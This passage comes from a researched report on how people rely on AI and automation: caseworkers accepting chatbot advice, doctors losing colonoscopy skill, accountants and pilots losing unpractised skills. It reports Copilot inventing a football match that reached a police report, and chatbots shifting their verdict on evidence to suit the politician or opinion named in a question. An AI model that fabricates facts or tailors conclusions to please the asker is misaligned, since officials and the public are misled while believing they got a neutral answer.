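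Using such knowledge takes practice. Many of Allegheny's call workers had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may be one reason they handled wrong scores so well. It is unclear whether workers hired since 2016, who have always had a score, would do the same.

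## Chatbot answers in public offices: food-assistance caseworkers in Los Angeles

American judges and child-welfare screeners often knew something about a case that the risk score left out. But people usually ask a chatbot about a benefit rule because they don't know the answer, so a wrong one is hard to spot. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers accepted a lot of wrong advice, rejected a lot of right advice, and could not tell a good chatbot from a poor one.

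### Setting the chatbot's accuracy

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Government staff decide who is eligible, while the caseworkers in the experiment help people apply. They often do this for a dozen or more programmes, so it is hard for them to become expert in each. They had about four years' experience on average, and roughly a fifth already used chatbots at least once a day.

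The researchers based 770 multiple-choice questions on mistakes that auditors commonly find in SNAP cases. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and specialists who had audited cases for two states revised them and checked the answers. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 questions. Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question.

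The researchers generated the suggestions in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They then picked the most helpful right answer to each question and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. By swapping right suggestions for wrong ones, they could set the chatbot's accuracy at any of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions) to 100%. Both models are now old, but the results remain useful because the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice.

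One question concerned a client who wanted to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment from the income that counts towards SNAP. A card beside the question gave the client's age, disability status and other details. The deduction is valid if she is over 60 and receives a disability or retirement benefit, but not if she is under 60 and not disabled. A caseworker who remembers only that medical travel is deductible will answer that the deduction is valid in both cases, and so will a chatbot that overlooks the card.

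Four questions in each test had answers that depended on the client's details in this way. Caseworkers got 33% of them right without help, 68% with a correct suggestion, and 7% with a wrong one. If the question about travel costs were typical of the four, a wrong suggestion would reduce the number of caseworkers giving the client correct advice from 33 in 100 to 7 in 100.

### Wrong advice followed, right advice ignored

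Suggestions helped caseworkers over the test as a whole. The last column below shows the average score caseworkers in each group would have received by accepting every suggestion.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average score | Score if they had accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 63% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 87% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 98% |

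The best chatbots raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, and the worst raised them by 8. But in every group, caseworkers scored lower than the chatbot would have alone, and the gap grew as the chatbot improved. Between the two groups with the most accurate chatbots, the chatbot's accuracy rose by 11 points and the caseworkers' score by three. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau" and say it starts when the chatbot is around 80% accurate.

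The gap is well established, but it is less certain that the gains flatten at 80% chatbot accuracy. Only five to eight people saw a chatbot at each accuracy level from 53% to 93%. A straight line, in which each extra point of chatbot accuracy adds about 0.6 points to the caseworkers' score, fits the data slightly better than the division into three groups, and would mean that the gains never flatten.

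The loss is clearest on hard questions. Caseworkers who saw only correct chatbot answers scored 65% on these questions, far above the 22% scored by those working unaided, but they still rejected the correct answer more than a third of the time.

The researchers measured the effect of wrong suggestions by comparing people's answers on the 35 questions that at least some of them saw with a wrong suggestion.

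| Share of answers that were right | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20 questions) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Accuracy fell most on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly without help. Gosciak and colleagues describe the fall as about two-thirds, but the drop from 75% to 29.7% is closer to 60%, and it is based on only four questions. The researchers labelled a question easy if the unaided group did well on it, then used that same group as the comparison. Some of the group's high score on those questions will have been luck, so the true fall is probably somewhat smaller. The gain on hard questions is probably somewhat smaller too, for the same reason.

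The table shows an under-reliance rate of 27% across the 35 questions. Each question had only one right answer, so a caseworker who answered wrong after a right suggestion must have rejected it. The over-reliance rate was at most 81.5%, the share of answers that were wrong after a wrong suggestion. The exact rate is unclear because a caseworker who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong option.

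Both failures may have the same cause. Someone who accepts a fixed share of suggestions regardless of their quality will follow a lot of bad advice from a poor chatbot and reject a lot of good advice from an excellent one. Caseworkers said they had used about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not vary significantly with its quality. The correlation between how accurate they thought it was and how accurate it really was was only 0.04. Those who had accepted more suggestions earlier in the test were also more likely to accept the next one.

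Gosciak and colleagues consider caseworkers' failure to use correct suggestions the bigger problem, given how accurate chatbots are becoming, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose a chatbot with 85% accuracy answers 100 questions like these 35. Its 15 wrong suggestions would reduce the number of correct answers caseworkers give by about three, while caseworkers would get about 23 questions wrong despite seeing the right answer. But they would have made most of those 23 mistakes anyway. The other three are new mistakes, and they would harm clients who would otherwise have received good advice.

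### How far the result carries

The test made the chatbot easy to use, since nobody had to work out what to ask and an expert had checked that every suggestion was clear. Even so, caseworkers answered only slightly faster with the suggestions, taking a median of about 37 seconds per question instead of 38. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, has a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles. It answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended, often because its answers included irrelevant detail.

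In another respect the test was harder than the job, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google, a chatbot of their own or any other tool. At work they could open the policy manual or ask a colleague. This makes the 0.04 correlation less surprising, since people who know about half the answers and can't look up the rest have little basis for judging a chatbot. The caseworkers also said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The experiment did not examine how they performed afterwards without the chatbot, which other researchers have tested with different tasks.

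Caseworkers deferred to the chatbot even when they were reading carefully. Some 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check halfway through, but among those who passed, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy on easy questions from 78.7% to 23.9%, a steeper fall than in the full group.

As a remedy, Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a motivated caseworker can check the answer. Nava's chatbot already does this, though the suggestions in the experiment did not. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, gives reason for caution. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a chatbot's help. When they judged that a citation supported the chatbot's answer, they adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they judged that none did. But they resisted wrong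 advice only 35% of the time with a supporting citation, compared with 92% without one. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to judge that a source supported it, so the figures don't prove that citations caused the difference. They do suggest that a citation can increase readers' trust in wrong answers as well as right ones.

### The football match that never took place

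Caseworkers in the experiment knew that the suggestions came from a chatbot, but if an official copies an answer into a file, the next reader may not know where it came from.

In October 2025, West Midlands Police were preparing for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. They recommended keeping Maccabi's supporters away, largely because of disorder in Amsterdam when the club played there a year earlier. Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which gathers advice on the safety of public events, agreed to the ban on 16 October.

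According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), a report by British members of parliament, some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A police commander's letter to the group's chair on 10 October contained some of this material. A longer police report, for a meeting on 24 October, added a match that never took place, between Maccabi and West Ham United in the UK on 9 November 2023. In his letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary quotes an interviewee from the force who called the match "an AI hallucination", meaning a falsehood that a chatbot presents as fact (Cooke, 2026).

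The ban was already eight days old, so the invented match cannot have caused it. But the group's chair had said the group would rely on the police report for a completely fresh look at the decision, and the ban stayed in place. The Copilot material about Amsterdam had reached the chair before the ban.

Several people could have caught the error by checking a list of West Ham's past matches. The employee who ran the search could have done so, and so could the commander who compiled the report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had bypassed it and that the officer in charge of intelligence had taken no part. Senior officers approved the report. In the Home Affairs Committee's view, the advisory group then failed to challenge the police evidence sufficiently, although the events in Amsterdam were public record. Everyone who read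 the report had some reason to assume that someone earlier had checked it.

The source of the error was also slow to emerge. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee in December that the match had come from "social media scraping". In January he said that it had come from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter of 12 January. Staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not initially told him. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised him for not finding out.

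Guildford retired within days, saying that the "political and media frenzy" was harming the force (Jacques, 2026, *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*). The force blocked all access to Copilot, according to LBC. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a member of staff (IOPC, 2026). It is examining an allegation that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

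Automation bias alone does not explain the affair. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's assessment, because it overstated Maccabi supporters' part in the disorder. According to the report, for example, they threw members of the public into a river. Dutch police told his inspectors that the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown into a canal by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke's conclusion fits the experiment in which Dutch officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement, though nobody has shown that confirmation bias is why the force did not check the Copilot material.

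The report also contained an error that did not come from software. It put the number of Dutch police deployed at 5,000, a figure Guildford later described as a "professional assumption", but Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. Blocking Copilot removes one source of false statements, but it would not have kept this one from reaching the council. The force might have caught both this error and Copilot's if it had put the whole report through its own intelligence checks.

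A label like the one the NGA puts on machine-made reports might have prompted someone to look up the match. But the label would have had to stay with that one sentence as it moved from a search result to a police report, and an employee who uses a tool without permission is unlikely to add a label.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Checking facts would have exposed the error about the West Ham match, but it is less useful when a chatbot's answer gives a slanted view of the evidence without stating anything false. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) describes small tests for this kind of slant, in which AlgorithmWatch asked chatbots the sort of questions that officials might ask.

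In one test, a policy analyst prompted the model for help answering emails from two German politicians' offices about regulating AI. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's reply to a centre-left politician's office said the evidence favoured strong regulation, while its reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor, said the evidence favoured caution about sweeping rules. Both replies expressed medium confidence.

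Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician. But the worries in the emails were also opposite, one about large companies entrenching their power and the other about the cost of compliance, so the model may have been agreeing with the stated opinion rather than reacting to the name. The distinction hardly matters for a minister's adviser, since a real request would often contain both a politician's name and an opinion.

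In another test, models rated an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. The same text scored 0.78 when attributed to an economics institute at a Swiss university and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The score fell because the model found it implausible that the foundation would say this. It is reasonable to doubt a quotation that seems out of character, but that doubt is a poor reason to mark down the argument itself. Many people would find a case for nuclear power more persuasive if it came from a known opponent.

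AlgorithmWatch did not measure how often such reversals happen. In other tests, similar changes made no difference, or the model's answer included a note that the request assumed a conclusion. The examples show that an official can get a skewed answer without asking for one, and that checking each sentence for accuracy may not reveal the skew.

Officials' conversations with chatbots are mostly secret, so it is hard to tell how much this affects government. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its staff, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025. The government later began winding it down as Copilot became available to many departments. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spent an hour or two a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry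 replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

Official guidance relies heavily on human review. The British government's AI Playbook tells officials to review and validate AI output. Marsh criticises this instruction for assuming that reviewers can tell what the AI contributed. He supports the German federal guidelines' advice to try several prompts for the same question. In the regulation example, an adviser who had also asked the question from the opposing politician's side would have received contradictory verdicts and known to read the evidence herself.

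## Doctors who find fewer polyps when the AI is switched off

Each caseworker in the Los Angeles experiment had the chatbot for the whole test or not at all, so the results cannot show whether using it changed how people worked without it. A study in Poland examined this question in 19 experienced doctors, who used AI to examine patients on some days and worked without it on others. On the days without it, they found precancerous growths in fewer patients than they had before the AI was introduced. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but its cause is much less certain.

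### What the doctor and the AI look for

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large intestine and inspects the lining on a screen, mostly while slowly pulling the tube back out. She looks for polyps, which are small growths on the lining. Some of them, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over the years, so she removes those she finds. Adenomas may be flat, tiny or hidden behind a fold, and doctors in routine practice miss 20% to 26% of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026).

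A clinic cannot count the adenomas its doctors miss, so it uses the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients. In the Polish study, it was 35.6% for people aged 60 or over and 14.8% for younger people.

The AI analyses the video during the procedure and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides whether it is one. The software can only analyse what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to wash the lining and look behind the folds.

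### A fall of six percentage points

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that installed polyp-detection AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The study compares procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before installation and the three months after. It leaves out each centre's first 100 procedures with the new system in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

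| | Procedures | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.009). After adjustment for differences between patients and between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). That corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%, close to the unadjusted 22.4%.

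Some doctors' rates fell much more than others'. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, in which a rate that was high partly through luck tends to fall whatever the doctors do.

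Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that with fewer than 100 procedures per doctor, his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more by chance. That is a good reason to ignore the results for individual doctors, but a weaker objection to the overall fall, which was measured across 1,443 procedures.

The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, as before (0.063 per procedure, compared with 0.062). The growths they no longer found were therefore probably less dangerous, but advanced adenomas were so rare in both periods that the study could have missed a moderate change.

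### Other things that changed that winter

After the AI arrived, the trial randomised which dates used it, but it could not randomise patients to the periods before and after its arrival. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could therefore have lowered the rate. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds that it is unclear how patients ended up in the group without AI. The trial paper partly answers this by reporting that the system switched on or off automatically by date for every patient. Doctors could not save the AI for difficult cases, though a clinic might still have booked different kinds of patient on different days.

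Patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues stress the second difference and adjusted for both, but they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients were having the examination. This matters because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed places to people on their waiting lists. If those people were less likely to have adenomas, the adjustment could easily have failed to account for it.

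Workload is another possible cause. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues list the increase as a possible confounder. But the study counted only diagnostic procedures, and some of the extra ones replaced screening that the centres had stopped doing, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of procedures in the study. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the tube, so they couldn't tell whether doctors were rushing.

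The last row of the table gives perhaps the best reason for doubt. An earlier randomised trial found that this software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have taken the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%. Instead, the rate with the AI on was 25.3%, so something seems to have lowered detection on AI days too. The doctors may have been searching less carefully every day, or the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. If the patients did have fewer adenomas, part of the fall on days without AI was not due to the doctors.

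Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to limit what else could change. But the doctors were still doing almost half of their procedures without AI, so disuse is an unlikely explanation. It is more plausible that they got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. An eye-tracking study that Zhou cites found that people's eyes moved over less of the image when the AI was on. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk has said that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less or examined patients differently, and did not test whether the drop was reversible.

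A third possibility is that the doctors moved their attention elsewhere, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call "skill reallocation" in a letter. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might concentrate on exposing more of the lining and judging which growths matter. This would be sensible while the AI is on. But the study did not measure how thoroughly the doctors exposed the lining, so there is no evidence that they shifted their attention this way.

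Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. Budzyń and Romańczyk had been more confident when the study came out, telling GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

### Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a larger Norwegian study with a different design, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This can be measured without a laboratory confirming that the polyp is an adenoma.

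| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors (100 to 1,000 earlier procedures) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland, and their odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish estimate (0.69 times the original odds) is therefore unlikely, but the data are still consistent with a fall of up to about five percentage points in the detection rate.

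Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a temporary habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether. The different measures could also explain the disagreement. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a study that counts only polyps of 5 mm or more would leave out much of the loss.

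A Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on that study, Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 colonoscopies over three years at a single hospital that used AI for some procedures and not others. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with a rate of at least 25%. So regularly switching between working with and without AI does not always lower unaided performance. However, the hospital's research team included developers of the software, and ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a small loss.

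This evidence doesn't show what happens to beginners. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 procedures, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase. They were not significantly better at finding polyps without AI in the last phase than in the first, which was about 17 months earlier on average. They might have stopped improving anyway, or the AI might have kept them from learning. Telling these explanations apart would take a control group of similar doctors who never used AI.

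*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. Still, in a survey of American health workers reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

### What patients gain while it is on

Any loss must be weighed against what the AI adds. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate this gain, because the doctors in them may have become worse at working without AI. Zhou answers that nobody can know this without checking whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI before.

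Suppose AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, but using it lowers doctors' detection rate by six points when it is off. A clinic then has a higher overall detection rate with AI if it is on in more than 43% of procedures. If the control groups in the trials had also lost six points, the true gain would be only two points, and the AI would have to be on in more than 75% of procedures.

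Results in everyday practice are less impressive than the trials suggest. In a three-month test at Zhou's institution, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of procedures with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using it. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) describes a randomised trial in German clinics that also found no clear difference. Many of the extra adenomas found in other trials are tiny, and the software leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026). No randomised trial has yet shown that the AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

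The case for AI is stronger in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance. The trial did not test how well radiologists who had got used to AI would read the images without it.

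Some systems now do better than doctors at diagnosis too. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) tested the company's own system against generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These gaps are large, although a simulated case supplies the answer to any question the doctor or system thinks to ask, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly.

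### When unaided skill still matters

Losing a skill may do no harm if the machine is better at it. In *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, the Spanish version of a New York Times article, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asked Rosenbluth whether the loss matters, since new technology has often made old skills obsolete. Few doctors today could examine a heart and lungs as their predecessors did before the stethoscope, and patients are no worse off.

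*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises the possibility that a supervising physician sometimes makes an AI's results less accurate. If the tool is very accurate, rejecting even a little of its correct advice can have this effect. Keeping doctors' unaided skill high would not help patients if doctors used it mainly to overrule correct answers.

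For colonoscopy, outages are a weak reason to worry about this loss of skill, though they are the most obvious one. Suppose a clinic does 10,000 procedures and has a working AI for all but 100 of them. With the same gain of eight percentage points and loss of six, it would find adenomas in 792 more patients when the AI was on and six fewer when it was off. A clinic can also postpone most colonoscopies until the system is back. The loss would matter more in emergency medicine, where doctors can't postpone treating a critically ill patient. It would also matter to a doctor who moves to a hospital without the software, or whose hospital stops using it, as Zhou's did.

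Unusual patients are a better reason to keep the skill. Pedersen and colleagues note that people with inflammatory bowel disease can have abnormal tissue that looks different from ordinary polyps, and that the software may not have been trained to recognize it. AI's benefit is also smaller or less consistent for sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that can also lead to cancer, than for adenomas. The Polish detection rate did not count these lesions, and the researchers agree with their critics that any loss of skill could be greater for them, because finding them takes more mental effort.

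Then there are the AI's own misses. A doctor will notice an unmarked polyp only if she is searching for herself. Suppose she would miss 25% of adenomas alone and the AI would miss 10%. If their misses were unrelated, together they would overlook only 2.5%. If she looked only at the boxes, they would overlook 10%. The patient would still be better off than with an unaided doctor, which supports Wachter's point, but four times as many adenomas would go unseen as when both were looking. (In practice the gap would be smaller, since an adenoma that is hard for a person to see is often hard for software too.)

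The AI may also become less accurate as patients and equipment change, because developers train it on data from one period. Omer Ahmad, a London gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human supervision. Laboratory tests can show that a doctor removed a harmless polyp, but they can't detect missed polyps, which never reach the laboratory. Someone has to be able to find those without AI, although a hospital could rely on a few specialists for this instead of every doctor.

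In The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025), the English version of the same article, Adam Rodman of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston worries that students and junior doctors may never acquire the skills the Polish doctors already had. He says some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training.

For doctors already in practice, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The records would take little effort to keep and would reveal any decline in performance early. But if the AI really adds eight percentage points to the detection rate, every 100 patients examined without it would include about eight whose adenomas the doctor would have found with it. Periods without AI may also not be enough, because the Polish doctors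 already worked without it on many days and their detection rate still fell. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest simulation, which would let doctors practise without exposing patients to the risk of missed adenomas. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established remedy yet.

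## Skills unused for years: an accounting department and airline pilots

The Polish doctors had worked with AI for only a few months. Studies of current AI cannot yet show what happens to people who leave a task to a machine for years, but older kinds of automation provide some evidence. Accountants at a Finnish company relied on tax software until their managers withdrew it, and airline pilots have spent most of their careers flying with autopilots and navigation computers.

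### Correct tax forms every year

The accountants' story comes from interviews first published in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018). The company, which provides accounting and IT services, had almost 1,000 employees. Its software handled fixed assets, long-lived possessions such as buildings, vehicles and machines. A business spreads each asset's cost over several years as depreciation. In Finland the amount in the accounts can differ from the amount on the tax return, and an accountant has to track the difference from year to year. If she doesn't, the two sets of figures diverge, and the cause is hard to find later.

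She entered an asset's cost and how to depreciate it, and the software calculated both sets of figures, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Its supplier updated it when the law changed. Unlike a chatbot, the software followed fixed rules, and it rarely failed.

In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that did not automate this work, so the accountants had to do it in Excel. They left out one step, allocating the depreciation differences, because the old software had always done it and they hadn't known the step existed. Months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. The company had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier.

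The 2018 paper reports that the software was used for over a decade, and Scientific American repeats this. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account, reports that it was used for seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

### How complacency fed itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop. Fixed-asset accounting was tedious, so the accountants gladly left it to the software. The results were right, so they became complacent and paid less attention. They stopped following how the software reached its figures and rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations. They stopped keeping up with tax law, and one recalled tuning out in training sessions because the software would take care of any changes. They also stopped checking the results, and another accountant pasted the software's suggested answers straight into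 her replies to the tax office.

These habits reinforced one another. Someone who no longer follows a calculation can't properly check its result, and without checking, she gets no reminder that her knowledge is out of date. As the accountants' skill declined, doing the work by hand would have become harder, which gave them more reason to rely on the software.

Managers went through a similar loop. The software saved time and caused no visible problems, so they saw little need to enforce training. They sent one accountant to outside courses and asked that person to teach the others. They encouraged the others to attend courses too, but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew. The trained accountant left soon after the company dropped the software.

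People usually discover that they have lost a skill by making mistakes, and the software prevented those. Questions from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, later asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from and was surprised to hear that they came from the software's report.

The explanation feature could not maintain the accountants' skills if they didn't read the explanations, and it may even have made matters worse. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that it reassured the accountants, who knew they could look up the reasoning if they ever needed it.

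### What the interviews can establish

In the 2018 paper, one accountant had forgotten things she once knew. Another had never done fixed-asset work before the software arrived, so she had never learned the skill.

The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss first-hand. They did not test anyone's skill before or after, so the size of the loss is unknown. The loop is their explanation of what people remembered. In two checks, other professional accountants found the explanation relevant to their work, which makes it more plausible but does not confirm it.

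Poor planning also contributed to the trouble. One accountant said the people choosing the new system had left out the allocation function as a "luxury feature" without understanding what it did. But accountants who still knew the work would probably have noticed that a required step was missing.

### Relearning the work

To recover their skills, the accountants studied old client files that they could still open in the discontinued software, and copied its tax forms into Excel to work out the software's logic. They read the law and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments. The company ran workshops on example cases and sent staff to courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants also wrote manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

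Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites the case to argue that withdrawing a system does not by itself restore the skills it displaced. The long recovery supports this argument. The recovery also depended partly on luck, because the old software still contained years of worked examples, and a department without access to its old system would have had less to learn from.

The software may still have been worth using. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered it highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency. It had saved a great deal of tedious work for years, and the company later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again. However, the accountants had remained legally responsible for the figures, and serious misconduct in tax reporting could lead to a prison sentence, so the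 company could hardly treat their knowledge as obsolete.

### Hands remember better than heads

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for about five hours and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

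The pilots' physical skills had lasted fairly well. While approaching the airport area on full automation, they strayed from 8% of the speeds and 2% of the altitudes they had to keep. When they flew by hand, without the display that shows how to steer, the figures were 15% and 10%. The differences were not statistically significant, although with 16 pilots the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. Only two pilots said they practised flying this way. Pilots struggled more when they had to break off a landing and climb away. They strayed from 38% of assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown set-ups and 6% in the other.

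Keeping track of the flight was harder. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer or its map. All had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 could tune the equipment and 15 reached the beacon, so nearly all remembered how to operate it. But four failed to set the course for the final approach, and seven misjudged the point for breaking off the approach by two nautical miles or more. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any of the errors the researchers counted.

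The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly switching off the system that warns of such failures.

| Number of pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter lagged | Compass heading wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
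| Identified the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the failures, but many did not then compare instruments, even when a working one was available. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the warning of a stall, in which the wings lose lift, and eight set it off at least four times.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who do not follow along while the computer navigates gradually lose the ability to navigate without it. That would resemble the accountants' loop, but the direction of cause is uncertain, because weaker pilots may find it harder to concentrate.

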